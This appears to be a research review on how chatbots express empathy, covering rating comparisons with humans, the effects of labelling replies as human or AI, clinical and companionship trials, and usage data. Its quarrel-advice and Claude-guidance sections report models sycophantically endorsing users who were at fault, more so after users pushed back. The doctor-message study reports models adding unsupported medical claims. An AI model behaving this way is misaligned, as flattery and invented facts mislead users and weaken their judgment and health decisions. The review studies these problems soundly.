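h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, h · v is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v = (1, 0) and τ = 2. If h is (3, 4), its position is 3, and nothing changes. If h is (1.5, 4), its position is 1.5, so the formula adds 0.5 to the first number and gives (2, 4). The second number, which might represent the subject of the conversation, does not change.

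Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. One tested emotional intelligence, which the researchers included because they suspected capping might weaken it. The harmful replies came from prompts that told the model to play a villain. For therapy-like conversations, Lu and colleagues give individual cases instead of a rate. All three models also started out as general assistants. A chatbot trained to be a loving listener would probably have a different usual character, and using capping to keep it in that character would help a distressed user only if the character was already safe.

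## Blind comparisons of chatbot and human empathy

In 2018, raters in Rashkin and colleagues' tests scored the human listeners higher for empathy than any of the models. In recent comparisons, the model usually scores higher. The higher-scoring models are general-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which learned from human preferences as well as from demonstrations, so their scores are evidence of how much empathy they express but don't isolate the effect of imitating human traits.

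In these studies, someone describes a good or bad experience, a person and a model each reply, and raters score the replies. If the researchers hide who wrote each reply, the scores depend on the wording and on the raters' guesses about who wrote it. If they name the source truthfully, the scores reflect how people react when they know they are dealing with a chatbot, as people usually do know. Researchers can also give all the raters text from a model and tell half of them that a person wrote it, so that any difference in scores comes from the label.

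An early comparison, from 2023, used questions people posted to doctors on Reddit. Health professionals who didn't know the sources preferred ChatGPT's answers to the doctors' in 78.6% of 585 cases and found them more empathetic. But Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that ChatGPT's answers were also significantly longer. The doctors may also have been short of time.

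### Selected writers and crisis-line volunteers

Ovsyannikova and colleagues gave the humans a better chance by selecting who wrote the replies. Ten online workers replied to ten descriptions of experiences, five good and five bad, and the researchers kept only the five workers whose replies a panel judged most compassionate. For two later experiments, they recruited five volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. GPT-4 wrote five replies to each description, and the researchers used all of them. The 556 raters saw one human reply and one GPT-4 reply together, scored each for compassion from 1 to 5, and chose the better one.

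| Experiment | Raters | Human writers | Human score | GPT-4 score | GPT-4's lead, source hidden | GPT-4's lead, source shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | Selected workers | 3.50 | 4.08 | 0.58 | – |
| 2 | 197 | Selected workers | 3.60 | 4.06 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 247 | Crisis-line volunteers | 3.47 | 4.08 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 58 | Crisis-line volunteers | 3.41 | 3.91 | – | 0.50 |

When raters knew who had written each reply, GPT-4's lead shrank by more than half in the second and third experiments but did not disappear. In the third, they preferred GPT-4's reply 62% of the time, compared with 74% when they didn't know the source. GPT-4's lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones (0.85 versus 0.32 in the first experiment).

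The crisis-line volunteers did no better than the selected workers. This may be because the volunteers normally help people by telephone, where they can hear the caller's voice and ask follow-up questions. There were also only five volunteers, which is a small sample.

In the fourth experiment, raters also judged how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. GPT-4 scored higher on all three, most clearly on caring (3.24 against 2.69), and these qualities statistically explained part of its lead in compassion. The description of "validating" includes agreeing with the person, so a chatbot that agrees too readily would score higher on this measure. The experiments did not test whether responders objected when they should have.

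### The same words with a different label

Anat Perry's argument about the effort human empathy takes implies that people should value the same reply more when they believe a human wrote it. Rubin, Li and colleagues, including Perry, tested this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people described their own emotional situations and received replies from a model, labelled as written by either an AI or a human. They found the supposedly human replies more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them.

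In the first study, participants waited 60 seconds while another participant or an AI supposedly wrote to them. The "human" group's ratings were modestly higher on average, by about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.34). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the "AI" group about 60% of the time.

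In the first experiment by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, GPT-4's lead had a d of 0.73. This isn't directly comparable with the d for the label, so it doesn't show that the wording matters twice as much. Each rater scored both kinds of reply, so the d for wording divides by the spread in raters' individual preferences between the two, while the d for the label divides by the spread between different people.

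Rubin and colleagues found the label effect with different models, reply lengths and delays. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a newer Google model and 272 participants, and found the effect again (d = 0.47). Zhao did not reproduce another finding, that people liked a "human" reply less if they suspected that AI had helped with it, though the smaller sample may have been too small to detect this.

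Labeling a reply as human or AI affects ratings of some kinds of empathy more than others. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, an account of the research from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, where one of the co-authors works, reports that the researchers had the model write replies that stressed understanding, shared feeling or concern. The label hardly changed ratings of the understanding replies, but the other two kinds were rated higher when labeled as human. People seem willing to accept that a program has understood them, but less willing to accept that it feels sad for them or wants to help.

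Studies disagree about whether AI or human replies rate higher when people know the true source. GPT-4's replies still rated higher than those of the crisis-line volunteers. In an earlier experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which Ovsyannikova and colleagues describe, truthfully labelled human and AI replies made people feel equally heard. With therapy transcripts, according to PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, the human text scored higher for empathy once readers learned the sources. The label may matter more in therapy because people expect more of a therapist than of a stranger who answers a single message.

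### Choosing a human anyway

Most of these studies assign people a reply, but *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) let them choose its source. In the first two of its four studies, participants imagined misfortunes, such as arriving to tell their father how much they cared about him and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each misfortune, they chose a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI", received a reply that really came from that source, and rated it on a seven-point scale.

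| Study | Participants | Human writers | Chose human | AI's lead in empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (all ratings combined) |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Selected workers and crisis-line volunteers | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Online workers replying to participants' own experiences | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans is consistent but mild. About a quarter of the participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time. Curiosity may have brought the figures closer to 50%, since participants had 20 choices and may have wanted to try both decks.

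AI's lead depends heavily on who the human writers are. It was large against student assistants and small in the third study, which used replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues. But half the situations in that study were happy, and AI has less of an advantage in those, so better human writers may not fully explain the smaller lead.

Letting people choose between a human and an AI also weakens the ratings. In the fourth study, a typical participant rated a human reply and an AI reply, each to a situation for which they had wanted that kind of reply. If people save their more painful or complicated troubles for other people, the human writers had the harder task.

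Participants also thought that AI had put more effort into its replies. This fits poorly with Perry's explanation of the label effect, which depends on human empathy taking effort. But effort did matter to participants, especially when it came from a person. In the second study, each extra point of perceived effort went with an extra 1.00 points for empathy in human replies and 0.59 in AI replies. Some participants may have judged effort by how long and careful the reply looked.

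People may want more from a reply than good wording, which would help explain the paradox. AI replies did not reliably feel more authentic than high-quality human replies or make people feel more connected to the writer. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that some participants in the studies by Rubin and colleagues chose to wait just to have a human read their account, even though they would get no reply. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that people were willing to wait days or weeks for a human response.

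In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that frequent AI users were not more inclined to choose AI. Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available, a situation that a choice between two decks can't test.

### Phrases that score well

The models may score high because they use the right phrases more reliably than people do. The best evidence for this comes from Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026). In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, they reversed the usual roles and had 968 people comfort a language model that was playing someone with a personal or workplace trouble, such as a death in the family or a lost job. Each person held three conversations, for a total of 2,904.

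A second model scored every supporter on six habits, each from 1 to 5. The total is

score = (elaboration + validation + understanding) − (advice + self-reference + dismissal)

The first three terms cover encouraging the other person to say more, affirming their feelings, and showing that you have understood. The last three cover giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to yourself, and dismissing the other person's feelings. Someone who scores 4, 4 and 3 on the good habits and 2, 1 and 1 on the bad ones gets 11 − 4 = 7. Scores can range from −12 to 12, and before any training, people's scores covered nearly that whole range.

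Between conversations, participants received feedback from an AI coach, watched two instructional videos of about a minute or less, did both, or did neither. The coach raised scores by 0.98 standard deviations (about 2.9 points), the videos by 0.55, and the combination by 1.26. People can therefore learn much of this style in minutes.

The coach and the scoring model worked from similar principles, so participants may partly have learned how to get high scores from the model. To check this, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 other people to pick the more empathetic of two conversations. They picked the higher-scoring one 73% of the time when the scores differed by 5 points, but only 51% of the time when they differed by 1. The researchers say an observer would prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time, but their fitted curve suggests roughly 58% for a gain of 2.9 points.

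Kumar and colleagues also built a taxonomy of what people wrote. They split the messages into 29,520 sentences and used a sparse autoencoder, a program that describes each sentence by the few features that fit it best, to find 128 recurring themes. Human annotators helped group these into four categories. Three are the familiar components of empathy: affective (25% of messages), cognitive (27%) and motivational, meaning compassion (26%). The fourth, "misattuned" (22%), covers messages that gave unwanted advice ("You just need to move on"), dismissed feelings or shifted the focus to the supporter.

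If a chatbot rarely writes replies that misjudge what the person feels, its average rating will be higher than the human average even if its best replies are no better than the best human ones. The psychologist Mark Thornton gives a similar explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. He compares a model's reply to the average of many people's guesses at a cow's weight, which is closer than most single guesses because individual errors cancel out.

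Kumar and colleagues tested four models as supporters in the same role-play. The models scored highly and used very similar wording. The researchers measured novelty as 1 minus a message's similarity to the closest message by another supporter, so an exact copy scores 0. The models averaged between 0.18 and 0.20, compared with about 0.44 for a random sample of people. The best tenth of human conversations averaged 0.35 to 0.38, so people who comfort others well also tend to sound more alike.

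Part of the gap in novelty arises because each model produced 20 conversations per situation, which is more like one person answering 20 times than 20 people answering once. Reliable phrasing probably explains some of the models' lead, but how much is unknown because no one removed the stock phrases from their replies to see whether the lead disappeared.

The scoring also reflects a particular view of comfort, in which unsolicited advice is a fault. A listener would lose points under Kumar and colleagues' scheme for telling the person hearing noises at night to check the back door.

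### From ratings to empathy

Even when the writer is a person, a high rating for empathy is a poor guide to what the writer feels. Kumar and colleagues found almost no relationship between how empathetic participants said they were and how well they expressed empathy (R² of at most 0.004, where 1 would be a perfect fit). After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring model rated only 9% as having done so effectively.

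Ratings might show that a reply gives its recipient something valuable, but the details of the comparisons matter. After the comparison with doctors, it is reasonable to worry that length affects the ratings. Coached participants improved without writing significantly more, so a higher score doesn't require a longer reply. But this doesn't show how much of GPT-4's lead came from length, because the main analyses by Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared the replies as written. Rubin and colleagues varied the length, but that helps only with measuring the effect of the label.

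Polish may also help raters in a "blind" test recognise which answers came from AI. *Empathy AI in healthcare* found that AI's answers looked most obviously like AI on the questions where its lead in compassion was largest. Recognition would tend to shrink that lead rather than create it, since people usually rate answers lower when they recognise them as AI's.

GPT-4 also beat selected workers and trained volunteers, so tired or careless human writers can't fully explain the result. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' fourth study rated AI higher even when judging replies to their own experiences, which suggests the result doesn't depend entirely on raters with no personal stake. However, the difference was only about a quarter of a point out of seven, and the situations were self-selected, which is a limitation.

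The questions may have favoured AI. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that they asked mainly about good qualities, and that if they had asked more about bad ones, they might have found AI replies more "disturbing" as well as more caring. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one participant called the chatbot's "mimicking empathy" annoying, while another found its message kind despite knowing it was automated.

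The human writers in all these studies were strangers rather than friends, and most of the comparisons involved a single reply. Cameron says he might accept less skilful empathy from somebody who knows him well. A friend can also remember the problem a week later or bring dinner, which a rating of one message doesn't measure.

A recipient's opinion may not settle whether empathy has value. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that a parent's empathy for a child keeps its value even if the child doesn't believe in it. By the same reasoning, lower ratings for replies labeled as AI don't prove that those replies are worthless.

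### Replies to different groups of users

An average rating can also hide differences between users. Ovsyannikova and colleagues' raters all lived in Canada or the United States, and the participants in Wenger and colleagues' second and third studies were American undergraduates. Users elsewhere may not share their approval.

Malik and colleagues found that four models expressed less empathy to users from "Confucian" countries. They also examined age and gender. Across the models, replies to users under 18 and to users described as gender-queer were often among those that differed most from replies to a user with no stated identity. When the only detail given was that the user was 55 or older, Llama-3-70B's score for exploring the person's feelings fell by 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 2. The effect of age almost vanished when gender and culture were also given.

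The content changed too. "Filial" and "piety" were among the words most typical of replies to users from Confucian cultures, though a woman in Seoul who has lost her job may not want to hear about her duty to her parents. "Prayer" was typical of replies to users from Catholic and Orthodox Europe. For several cultures, including African-Islamic and Latin American ones, some models' replies reflected the user's stated background more than the experience the user described.

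Nobody from the groups concerned rated the replies, so Malik and colleagues can't say which differences were welcome. The models also received each identity as an explicit label, whereas real users mostly reveal theirs gradually through what they write.

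## Trials with people who use the chatbots

Unlike the ratings in the previous section, trials can show whether people become less depressed, see more of their friends or apologise after a quarrel. Researchers can attribute such changes to expressed empathy only if they compare two versions of a chatbot that differ in little else, which few trials do. Most trials also test a general-purpose model given a prompt, rather than one trained on demonstrations of empathy.

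### Treatment for mental health problems

Therabot, a smartphone app from Dartmouth College in the United States, learned from demonstrations in the form of therapy dialogues written by experts. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Within each of these groups, the researchers randomly assigned people to use Therabot, with daily prompts, or to join a waiting list.

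In a randomized trial, 106 participants received Therabot, a therapy chatbot, while others were on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports significant improvements in the symptoms of those who received it. Their depression, anxiety and disordered eating decreased more than those of the waiting-list group, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

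Therabot was compared with a waiting list, which is easy to outperform. People on the list knew they were getting nothing yet, while Therabot's users had something to do every day and a reason to expect improvement. A decent self-help app might have done better than the waiting list too. Staff monitored Therabot's conversations and could step in if something went wrong, so the result applies to a supervised chatbot. Participants said they could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional, but nobody in the trial was assigned to see one.

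Therabot's developers wanted to combine proven techniques with what psychotherapists call nonspecific factors, which are features that many therapies share, such as a good relationship between therapist and patient. Expressed empathy is usually counted among them. But the trial tested only one version of Therabot, so it can't show how much the empathy contributed. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* lists three reasons that Heinz and colleagues suggest for Therabot's success: it drew on therapies already known to work, people could use it whenever they liked, and its conversation was natural and personal. Including a version that gave the same advice in a flat tone would have helped to test whether warmth was another reason.

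### Suggestions for peer supporters

HAILEY, a system from 2021, helps one of the two people in a conversation word their replies. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* describes a trial of HAILEY with TalkLife users. HAILEY is an improved version of PARTNER, the model trained with rewards for making replies more empathetic, and was trained on 3.2 million pairs of posts and replies.

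In one example, someone posts that their job is getting more stressful every day, and a supporter types, "Don't worry! I'm there for you." HAILEY suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" The supporter can accept, rewrite or ignore the suggestions.

The researchers randomly assigned 139 supporters to write with HAILEY and 161 to write without it. Everyone first had a short lesson in empathy, then answered ten old TalkLife posts on a separate site. Other TalkLife users preferred the replies written with HAILEY 46.9% of the time and those written without it 37.4% of the time, and rated them equal the rest of the time. On the automatic empathy scale from 0 to 6, replies written with HAILEY averaged 1.77, about 20% higher than the 1.48 average for those written without it. The users' preferences are better evidence than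 the automatic scores, because PARTNER was trained on the same kind of score.

Supporters who said afterwards that they had found the writing hard scored 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without it. Those who hadn't found it hard scored 1.79 with it and 1.60 without. HAILEY therefore seems to have brought those who struggled almost level with the rest. But because supporters were asked about difficulty only afterwards, HAILEY may have affected who reported it, so the people who struggled in the two groups may not be comparable.

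Even without AI, supporters in the control group wrote much more empathetically than was usual on TalkLife. Their replies scored 0.37 points higher on average than the original TalkLife replies to the same posts, which averaged 1.11. That difference is larger than the 0.29 points that HAILEY added. Some of the control group's advantage probably came from the short lesson and some from the kind of person who volunteers for such a study.

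Nobody in distress received any of these replies. The researchers considered it too risky to ask support seekers how the replies felt, and they filtered out posts about suicide and self-harm. They cite psychotherapy research that links therapists' expressed empathy to better results for patients, but this doesn't show that a sentence from HAILEY would have the same effect. Some supporters pointed out that a person may want practical steps more than empathy. Another complained that the suggestions were repeatedly worded as if the supporter had "been through the same thing". A supporter who accepted such a suggestion could end up claiming an experience they had never had.

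### Editing doctors' messages

Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to medicine in *From Generation to Collaboration*. They took 163 questions from men whose prostates had been removed because of cancer, along with the doctors' replies, which averaged 66 words. They then prompted four language models, with no extra training for the task, to edit the replies to sound more empathetic.

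The researchers' main concern was whether the medical content survived. They had a model split each message into separate medical facts and check the facts in both directions:

- **Recall** is the share of the doctor's facts that the edited message still contains.
- **Precision** is the share of facts in the edited message that the doctor's reply supports.

Suppose a doctor writes, "Your PSA is 0.1. Repeat the test in three months." (PSA is a blood marker for prostate cancer.) The edited version reads, "I know how worrying the wait must be. Your PSA is 0.1, so the cancer is gone." The edited version leaves out one of the doctor's two facts, the repeat test, so recall is 1/2. It contains two facts, and the doctor's message doesn't support the claim that the cancer is gone, so precision is also 1/2. The sentence about worry affects neither figure because it is not a medical fact.

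Gemini-2.5-Flash kept 92% of the doctors' facts, and 9% of the facts in its edited messages had no support in the original. The other three models kept 78% to 80% of the doctors' facts, and 21% to 25% of the facts in their edited messages had no support. These figures somewhat overstate the errors. Two researchers checked the facts that the program had flagged in Llama-3.1's edits and agreed that 84% of the supposed additions were real and 73% of the supposed omissions were really missing.

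Two urologists read Llama-3.1's 163 edits without seeing the program's results and found possible fabrications or clinical errors in 32 of them. Thirteen recommended follow-up that the doctor hadn't mentioned, which could cause worry and unnecessary appointments. Another 11 contained mistaken or speculative medical statements. The rest gave unneeded advice, such as using a more cushioned seat, or had a falsely reassuring or alarming tone.

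In the most useful experiment, Luo and colleagues varied only the amount of empathy requested, asking Gemini for "Empathic", "High Empathic" and "Extreme Empathic" edits of the same replies. Precision fell from 0.91 to 0.80 and then 0.78, while recall hardly changed, because Gemini kept what the doctor had written but added more of its own at each level. On average, the edited replies contained 1.45 times as many facts as the originals at the lowest level and 2.41 times as many at the highest. The problem was worst for short replies, perhaps because Gemini treated them as incomplete.

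On the 14 questions that didn't depend on a patient's own records, a stricter prompt raised recall from 0.95 to 0.99 and precision from 0.89 to 0.93. The AI judges rated the edits made with this prompt as less empathetic than the freer ones, but across all the questions they still preferred them to the doctors' own replies more than 90% of the time. They preferred the doctor's version to an edit in a few cases, some where the doctor had written an unusually personal reply and others where the model had cut a reference to an earlier meeting.

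Luo and colleagues worked from old messages, so their study can't show whether patients would have understood the edited replies better, trusted them more or followed the advice. It does show that asking a model for more empathy can have a drawback even when the model is given the right answer.

### Companionship

People who use a chatbot for company may spend months with it, so researchers look at loneliness and dependence instead of single replies. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a joint study by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. The text version was ordinary ChatGPT. For the voices, the researchers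 wrote system prompts that made the neutral voice more professional and the engaging voice more responsive and expressive.

The table shows how empathetic each version was, according to an automatic classifier, and how its users compared with text users at the end of the trial. Loneliness is scored from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. Both comparisons adjust for users' starting scores and time spent with the chatbot.

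| Version | Messages showing empathy | Minutes a day | Loneliness, compared with text | Dependence, compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 47% | 4.35 | – | – |
| Neutral voice | 29% | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice | 43% | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 |

Text users saw the most empathy in the chatbot and were the most dependent on it, but users of the engaging voice saw nearly as much empathy and were the least dependent, so empathy and dependence didn't rise together. All the differences are tiny on scales of three or four points. The comparison between the two voices comes closest to isolating the effect of warmth, although the prompts changed both how the chatbot sounded and what it talked about. Users made more small talk with the engaging voice and asked the neutral one for advice more often.

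Adjusting for time spent talking is a weakness. People talked longer with the voices, and longest with the engaging one, so how long they talked depended partly on which version they used. If a warm voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, the adjustment hides some of that effect.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Fang and colleagues did not assign anyone to long or short use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk more. Over the four weeks, average loneliness fell slightly, and so did time spent with other people. Because every participant had a chatbot, the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, and most had never used a companion chatbot before, so the results may not apply to someone who spends every evening with one.

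In an exploratory analysis, participants who thought the chatbot was affected by their emotions and shared them were more dependent on it at the end of the trial. Those who thought it recognised their troubles and was concerned about them socialised more with other people. These are only associations, and people's circumstances may have shaped how they saw the chatbot. But they give developers a reason to test replies that claim to share a feeling, such as "I feel your pain", separately from replies that express concern, such as "I hope tomorrow goes better".

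Unlike the ChatGPT trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) had a comparison group. It assigned some participants to talk to the companion chatbot Replika each day and others to play word games. The Replika users could talk about anything, and the researchers asked to see the conversations only at the end, to keep participants' behaviour natural. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, with 183 people over 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

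This result casts doubt on the assumption that a sympathetic chatbot must be addictive, but a habit is different from emotional dependence. Someone who does a word puzzle every morning may not miss the app much when it disappears, while someone who opens Replika once a week may be distraught to lose it. The trial also can't isolate the effect of empathy, because Replika and word games differ in almost every way.

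*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a longer period, but it is a survey without random assignment. It questioned 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and about a year later reached 439 of them again, of whom 108 had given up chatbots. The study links sustained use of a companion to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. The researchers corrected statistically for the many users who dropped out of the study. But people whose friendships were already fading may have been more likely to keep using a companion, so the survey can't establish whether the companion use or the loss of contact came first.

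### Advice on quarrels

A user who describes a quarrel usually wants sympathy, and sympathy can easily turn into taking sides. In the 2026 version of their study, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues report that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. According to Live Science's *AI for breakup texts?*, the figure covers both general requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, so the human endorsement rate for those posts was zero. The models' average was 51%. A percentage increase over zero can't be calculated, so the 49% figure seems to be a difference in percentage points.

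The endorsements are often subtle. The Decoder describes a visitor who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply said visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the visitor's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate. Another user had hidden two years of unemployment from a girlfriend, and one model's reply suggested that this came from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

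Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. For their experiment with real quarrels, they made two chatbots by giving GPT-4o different system prompts. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. Each participant had eight exchanges with one of the two. The researchers checked that the agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do.

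For the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers chose four Reddit posts whose writers GPT-4o had defended, wrongly by the forum's standards. They used GPT-4o's original replies as the agreeable ones and had it write disapproving versions that kept its usual style but followed a human critic's arguments. In one experiment, they also had it rewrite both sets in the tone of a close friend, so that each post had warm and neutral versions of both the agreeable and the disapproving reply.

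The table shows how people who got agreeable replies differed from those who got disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in an imagined quarrel. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Because the quarrel was invented, apologising had no real consequences for the writer, but the letter is still closer to an actual apology than a rating is.

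The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise, rather than agreement making them less willing. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. They did not measure what participants would have done without any advice, which would have shown how much each chatbot influenced them.

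Participants trusted a reply more and thought it was better when its label led them to believe a person had written it, much as in the label experiments by Rubin and colleagues. But they were no more likely to be swayed by it. Telling users that they are talking to a program is therefore unlikely to protect them from its flattery.

The agreeable chatbot mentioned the other person in the quarrel, and that person's point of view, less often. This may be why its replies made people less willing to apologise, though the researchers examined this only as an exploratory question. A chatbot that sympathises with a user over a sister's rudeness could still ask what might have upset the sister. But participants were 13% more willing to use the agreeable chatbot again for similar questions, so a developer who trains on users' preferences has little reason to train a chatbot to ask about the other person.

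### Where empathy and benefit coincide

The areas differ in whether anyone measured a benefit, as well as in how the chatbot came by its manner.

| Area | Comparison | Source of the chatbot's manner | Result for the people it was meant to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health treatment | Therabot or a waiting list | Dialogues by experts | Fewer symptoms |
| Peer support | Supporters with or without HAILEY | Forum replies and rewards for empathy | None measured |
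| Doctors' messages | Original or edited replies | Prompts | None measured |
| Companionship | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice | Prompts for the two voices | Tiny differences in loneliness and dependence |
| Companionship | Replika or word games | A commercial product | Word games more habit-forming |
| Advice on quarrels | Agreeable or disapproving, warm or neutral | Prompts and rewritten replies | Agreement made people less willing to make amends |

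Expressed empathy accompanied a clear benefit only in the Therabot trial, which also included therapy techniques, daily prompts and human supervision. Therabot had the most carefully chosen demonstrations of the chatbots in these trials, which is encouraging for trait imitation. But the experts who wrote them were showing how to treat patients, so a model that copies them learns when to suggest an exercise or question a belief as well as how to sound kind. A model would learn little about questioning a belief from ESConv or EmpatheticDialogues.

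Only Cheng and colleagues varied warmth and agreement separately and measured their effects on people. Agreement caused the harm, while the warm style made no significant difference. This suggests that a developer could remove the flattery and keep the friendly tone. However, the warm replies imitated a close friend's casual manner, which is not quite the same as showing an understanding of someone's feelings. Each participant also read only one reply, about an imagined quarrel.

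The researchers also settled the content before they changed the tone, whereas a chatbot in use produces both at once. Luo and colleagues found that Gemini's content changed when they asked for more empathy, even though it had a doctor's reply to work from. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues found that models made more factual errors after warmth training. Warmth may therefore be harmless to a reader when someone else has settled the facts and advice, but riskier when the model has to supply them.

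## Observations of chatbots in public use

In a trial, researchers decide who uses a chatbot, for what and for how long. After release, people use it at all hours, for months, and for purposes nobody tested. Records of public use can therefore reveal problems that the designers did not foresee, but they rarely show what caused them. Companies change many things between versions of a chatbot, so researchers can seldom trace a change in its behaviour to one part of the training.

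### How many conversations seek support or company

To protect privacy, companies usually have a language model read and sort conversations instead of employees. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. The model removed requests for stories, blog posts and other writing, then kept conversations in which the user seemed to have come to Claude with an emotional or psychological need, including advice about other people, coaching, counselling, companionship and romantic roleplay. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%, partly because Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic roleplay.

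Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. They left out deleted conversations, people who said they were under 18, and people who had not let OpenAI train on their messages. If teenagers and people with embarrassing troubles are more likely to confide in a chatbot, the sample understates how often people confide in ChatGPT.

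Surveys give higher figures because they count anyone who has ever used a chatbot for support. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed American adults in February.

| Source | Unit | Emotional support or personal advice | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude conversations | 2.9%, including company | Under 0.5%, including roleplay |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages | 1.9% | 0.4% (games and roleplay) |
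| Pew Research Center | US adults | 10% | 4% |

These figures are compatible because the first kind measures the share of messages and the second measures the share of people. If someone asks a chatbot a hundred questions about spreadsheets and one about their marriage, only about 1% of their messages are about their marriage, but they still count as a person who has asked about it. According to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support. A small share of messages can also be a large number. ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million.

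People also differ widely in how much they use chatbots for support, which averages don't show. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study to the trial by Fang and colleagues, used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of affective use, such as pet names, affection and requests for support. Among about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most showed a typical sign in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few users showed them in more than half of their conversations.

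Some of these heavy users became more emotional in their conversations over the three months of the study, and others less. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model or events in the users' lives caused the changes.

### How often Claude disagrees

In the 2025 data, Claude resisted what users said or asked for in less than 10% of supportive conversations, most often for safety reasons, such as when a user asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. Users' language became slightly more positive between their first three messages and their last three. Anthropic notes that this may be simply because people describe a problem first and discuss it more neutrally later.

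A low rate of disagreement is not necessarily a fault, since many users may have said nothing that a chatbot should have disputed. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) therefore looked for sycophancy directly. In about 6% of conversations in March and April 2026, users asked what they should do in their own lives. This is not evidence of growth since 2025, because the new category includes careers and personal finance, while the old one included companionship.

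An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In a typical case, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side. The rate of sycophancy was 18% when the user had disputed Claude's answer and 9% when they had not. Users disputed its answers most often in conversations about relationships.

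Anthropic thinks this happens partly because it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic. This is plausible but untested, because Anthropic did not have a less empathetic version of Claude for comparison.

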